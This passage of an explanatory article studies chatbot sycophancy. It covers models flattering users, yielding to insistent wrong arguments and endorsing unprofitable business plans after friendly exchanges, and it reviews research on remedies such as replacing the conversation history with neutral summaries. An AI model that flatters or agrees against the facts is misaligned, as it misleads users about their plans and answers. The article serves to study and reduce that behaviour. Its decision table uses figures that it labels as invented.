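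Removing one link between the behaviours can reduce them much more. If, from the start, flattery did not increase agreement, the three behaviours would average 0.04 after ten replies. Only overconfidence would then increase agreement, and because agreement would be lower, it would increase flattery and overconfidence less.

It is hard to know which link or behaviour to target. Psychologists who study networks of symptoms have proposed targeting either central symptoms, which have many links or strong ones, or bridge symptoms, which connect separate groups, such as the symptoms of depression and those of anxiety. In *The Differential Role of Central and Bridge Symptoms in Deactivating Psychopathological Networks*, Castro, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on 51 published networks by deleting symptoms one at a time in different orders and measuring how quickly each network fragmented.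 The table shows averages that leave out the most extreme networks.

| Order of deletion | Largest increase in separate pieces | Symptoms deleted before half the links were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Most links first | 2.29 | 23.5% |
| Strongest total links first | 1.81 | 27.5% |
| Strongest bridges first | 1.77 | 25.9% |
| Most shared between groups first | 1.19 | 30.0% |
| Random | 0.93 | 18.7% |

The first three orders split the networks into significantly more pieces than random deletion did. But random deletion removed half the links soonest, and Castro and colleagues conclude that the evidence only moderately supports treating central and bridge symptoms first.

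The figure for random deletion, 18.7%, is hard to explain. A link remains only if both of its symptoms do, so after deleting a random share f of the symptoms, about (1 − f)² of the links should remain. Halving the links should therefore require deleting about 29% of the symptoms. If the true figure is near 29%, deleting the symptoms with the most links first has a modest advantage on this measure too.

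The simulations also delete symptoms from a fixed diagram and do not model how this changes the activity of the remaining ones. Castro and colleagues cite another simulation that did model how activity spreads, in which deactivating bridge symptoms was more effective than deactivating central ones. All 51 networks came from comparisons between people at one time, so their links may not be causal.

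Castro and colleagues mention that a symptom may look central because it is closely related to a hidden cause, a problem that matters especially for chatbots. If flattery were the clearest sign of an eager-to-please persona, it would correlate strongly with every other behaviour and look like the ideal target, but removing it would change nothing else. Developers cannot choose a target from correlations, so they would have to remove each behaviour in turn and see whether the others change.

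### Clearing the conversation

A loop that runs through the transcript should stop if the transcript disappears. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested several ways of getting a model to recover after a user had argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence. The measure was:

gap = P(wrong answer after recovery) − P(wrong answer in a clean conversation)

A gap of zero means the argument has no remaining effect. Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of factual questions (14 combinations) and counted a combination as recovered only if the answers were almost the same as in a clean conversation.

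| Attempted remedy | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 of 14 |
| The user admits to having been wrong | 2 of 14 |
| The developer's instructions warn about the pressure | 2 of 14 |
| The model is asked to check its answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | 11 of 14 |
| A reconstruction of the facts replaces the history | 12 of 14 |
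| The history is deleted | 14 of 14 |

The full recovery in the last row is almost guaranteed, because the model then reads nearly the same text as in a clean conversation. The verbal remedies worked poorly, which is a more useful result. The average gap was still 0.30 after a simple request to ignore the pressure. A long but neutral conversation left no gap, and merely mentioning the wrong answer left a smaller one, so the user's insistence mattered.

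In the five combinations with large gaps that Shnaidman examined, deleting the most insistent message reduced the average gap from 0.46 to 0.41, and deleting the two most insistent reduced it to 0.28. The gap reached zero only when all the pressure was removed. Correcting early should therefore be easier, since there is less to remove.

These results do not show which explanation is correct, because deleting the history would both break a loop and remove the messages that had activated a persona. Shnaidman also notes that the history contained both the user's arguments and the model's own answers, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

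*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing only the model's replies from real conversations, using four models including GPT-5.2. When each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary, the next reply was often as good as with the full transcript, or better. Removing the replies entirely lowered quality modestly, and deleting the user's messages as well lowered it a lot. Earlier replies can carry errors forward. In one conversation, a user asked for code using a different method, and the model wrongly kept a setting from its previous attempt. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes the same problem with early misreadings, which can keep biasing the model even after the user has supplied enough information to correct them.

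Removing earlier replies can also remove useful information. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that removal helped when the model's intermediate answers had introduced errors. On other tasks, good earlier replies had restated safety conditions that were easy to overlook, and removing those replies eliminated the benefit. None of these three studies measured sycophancy, so they show the drawbacks of a shorter transcript but not how much flattery or agreement it would prevent.

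### Choosing what to try first

Suppose the company behind the houseplant chatbot finds that 30% of the chatbot's assessments of bad business plans endorse the plan, mostly after several friendly exchanges, and the company does not know why. One option is to have the model assess each plan from a neutral summary that leaves out the user's excitement and the model's earlier praise. For a subscription box, the summary would give the price of 25 dollars, the supply cost of 30 dollars, and the user's question about whether the box can make a profit.

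The summary should help under both explanations, because it removes both the text that would sustain a loop and the excited message that might have activated a persona. The model already gives the right answer when someone asks in neutral terms. The summary would help least if the eager-to-please persona were the model's default in every conversation.

Invented figures show how the company could compare its options. Each is the share of assessments that would still endorse a bad plan.

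| First step | If there is a shared cause | If there is mutual reinforcement | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the plan from a neutral summary | 15% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Steer against the persona direction | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Edit the praise out of earlier replies | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |

With these figures, steering is the better first step only if the company is more than 75% sure there is a shared cause. Steering may also change how the model handles harmful requests, whereas the company can stop using summaries at any time. The summary has to keep the user's real constraints and any earlier warnings. If the same model writes it, words such as "promising" could carry the sycophancy over. A fixed form with spaces for prices, costs and assumptions would reduce that risk.

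If the summary works, the company still won't know the cause, because the summary removes several things at once. Removing only the praise is a poor first remedy but a much better test of the cause. To detect a fall from 30% to 15%, the company would need about 120 conversations with the praise and 120 without it.

If endorsements fall, the praise was helping to cause them, directly or through a persona, and the company should keep unearned praise out of the transcript. If endorsements stay at about 30%, the company could next rewrite only the user's excited messages in neutral language. If endorsements, flattery and overconfidence then all fall in the very next reply, that suggests the excited messages activate a shared cause, which would make steering or broader training more worthwhile. If nothing changes, earlier endorsements may be leading to later ones, or the persona may be the model's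 default. Starting a new conversation with a neutral message would help to tell these apart, because a default persona should still affect the reply when there are no earlier endorsements.
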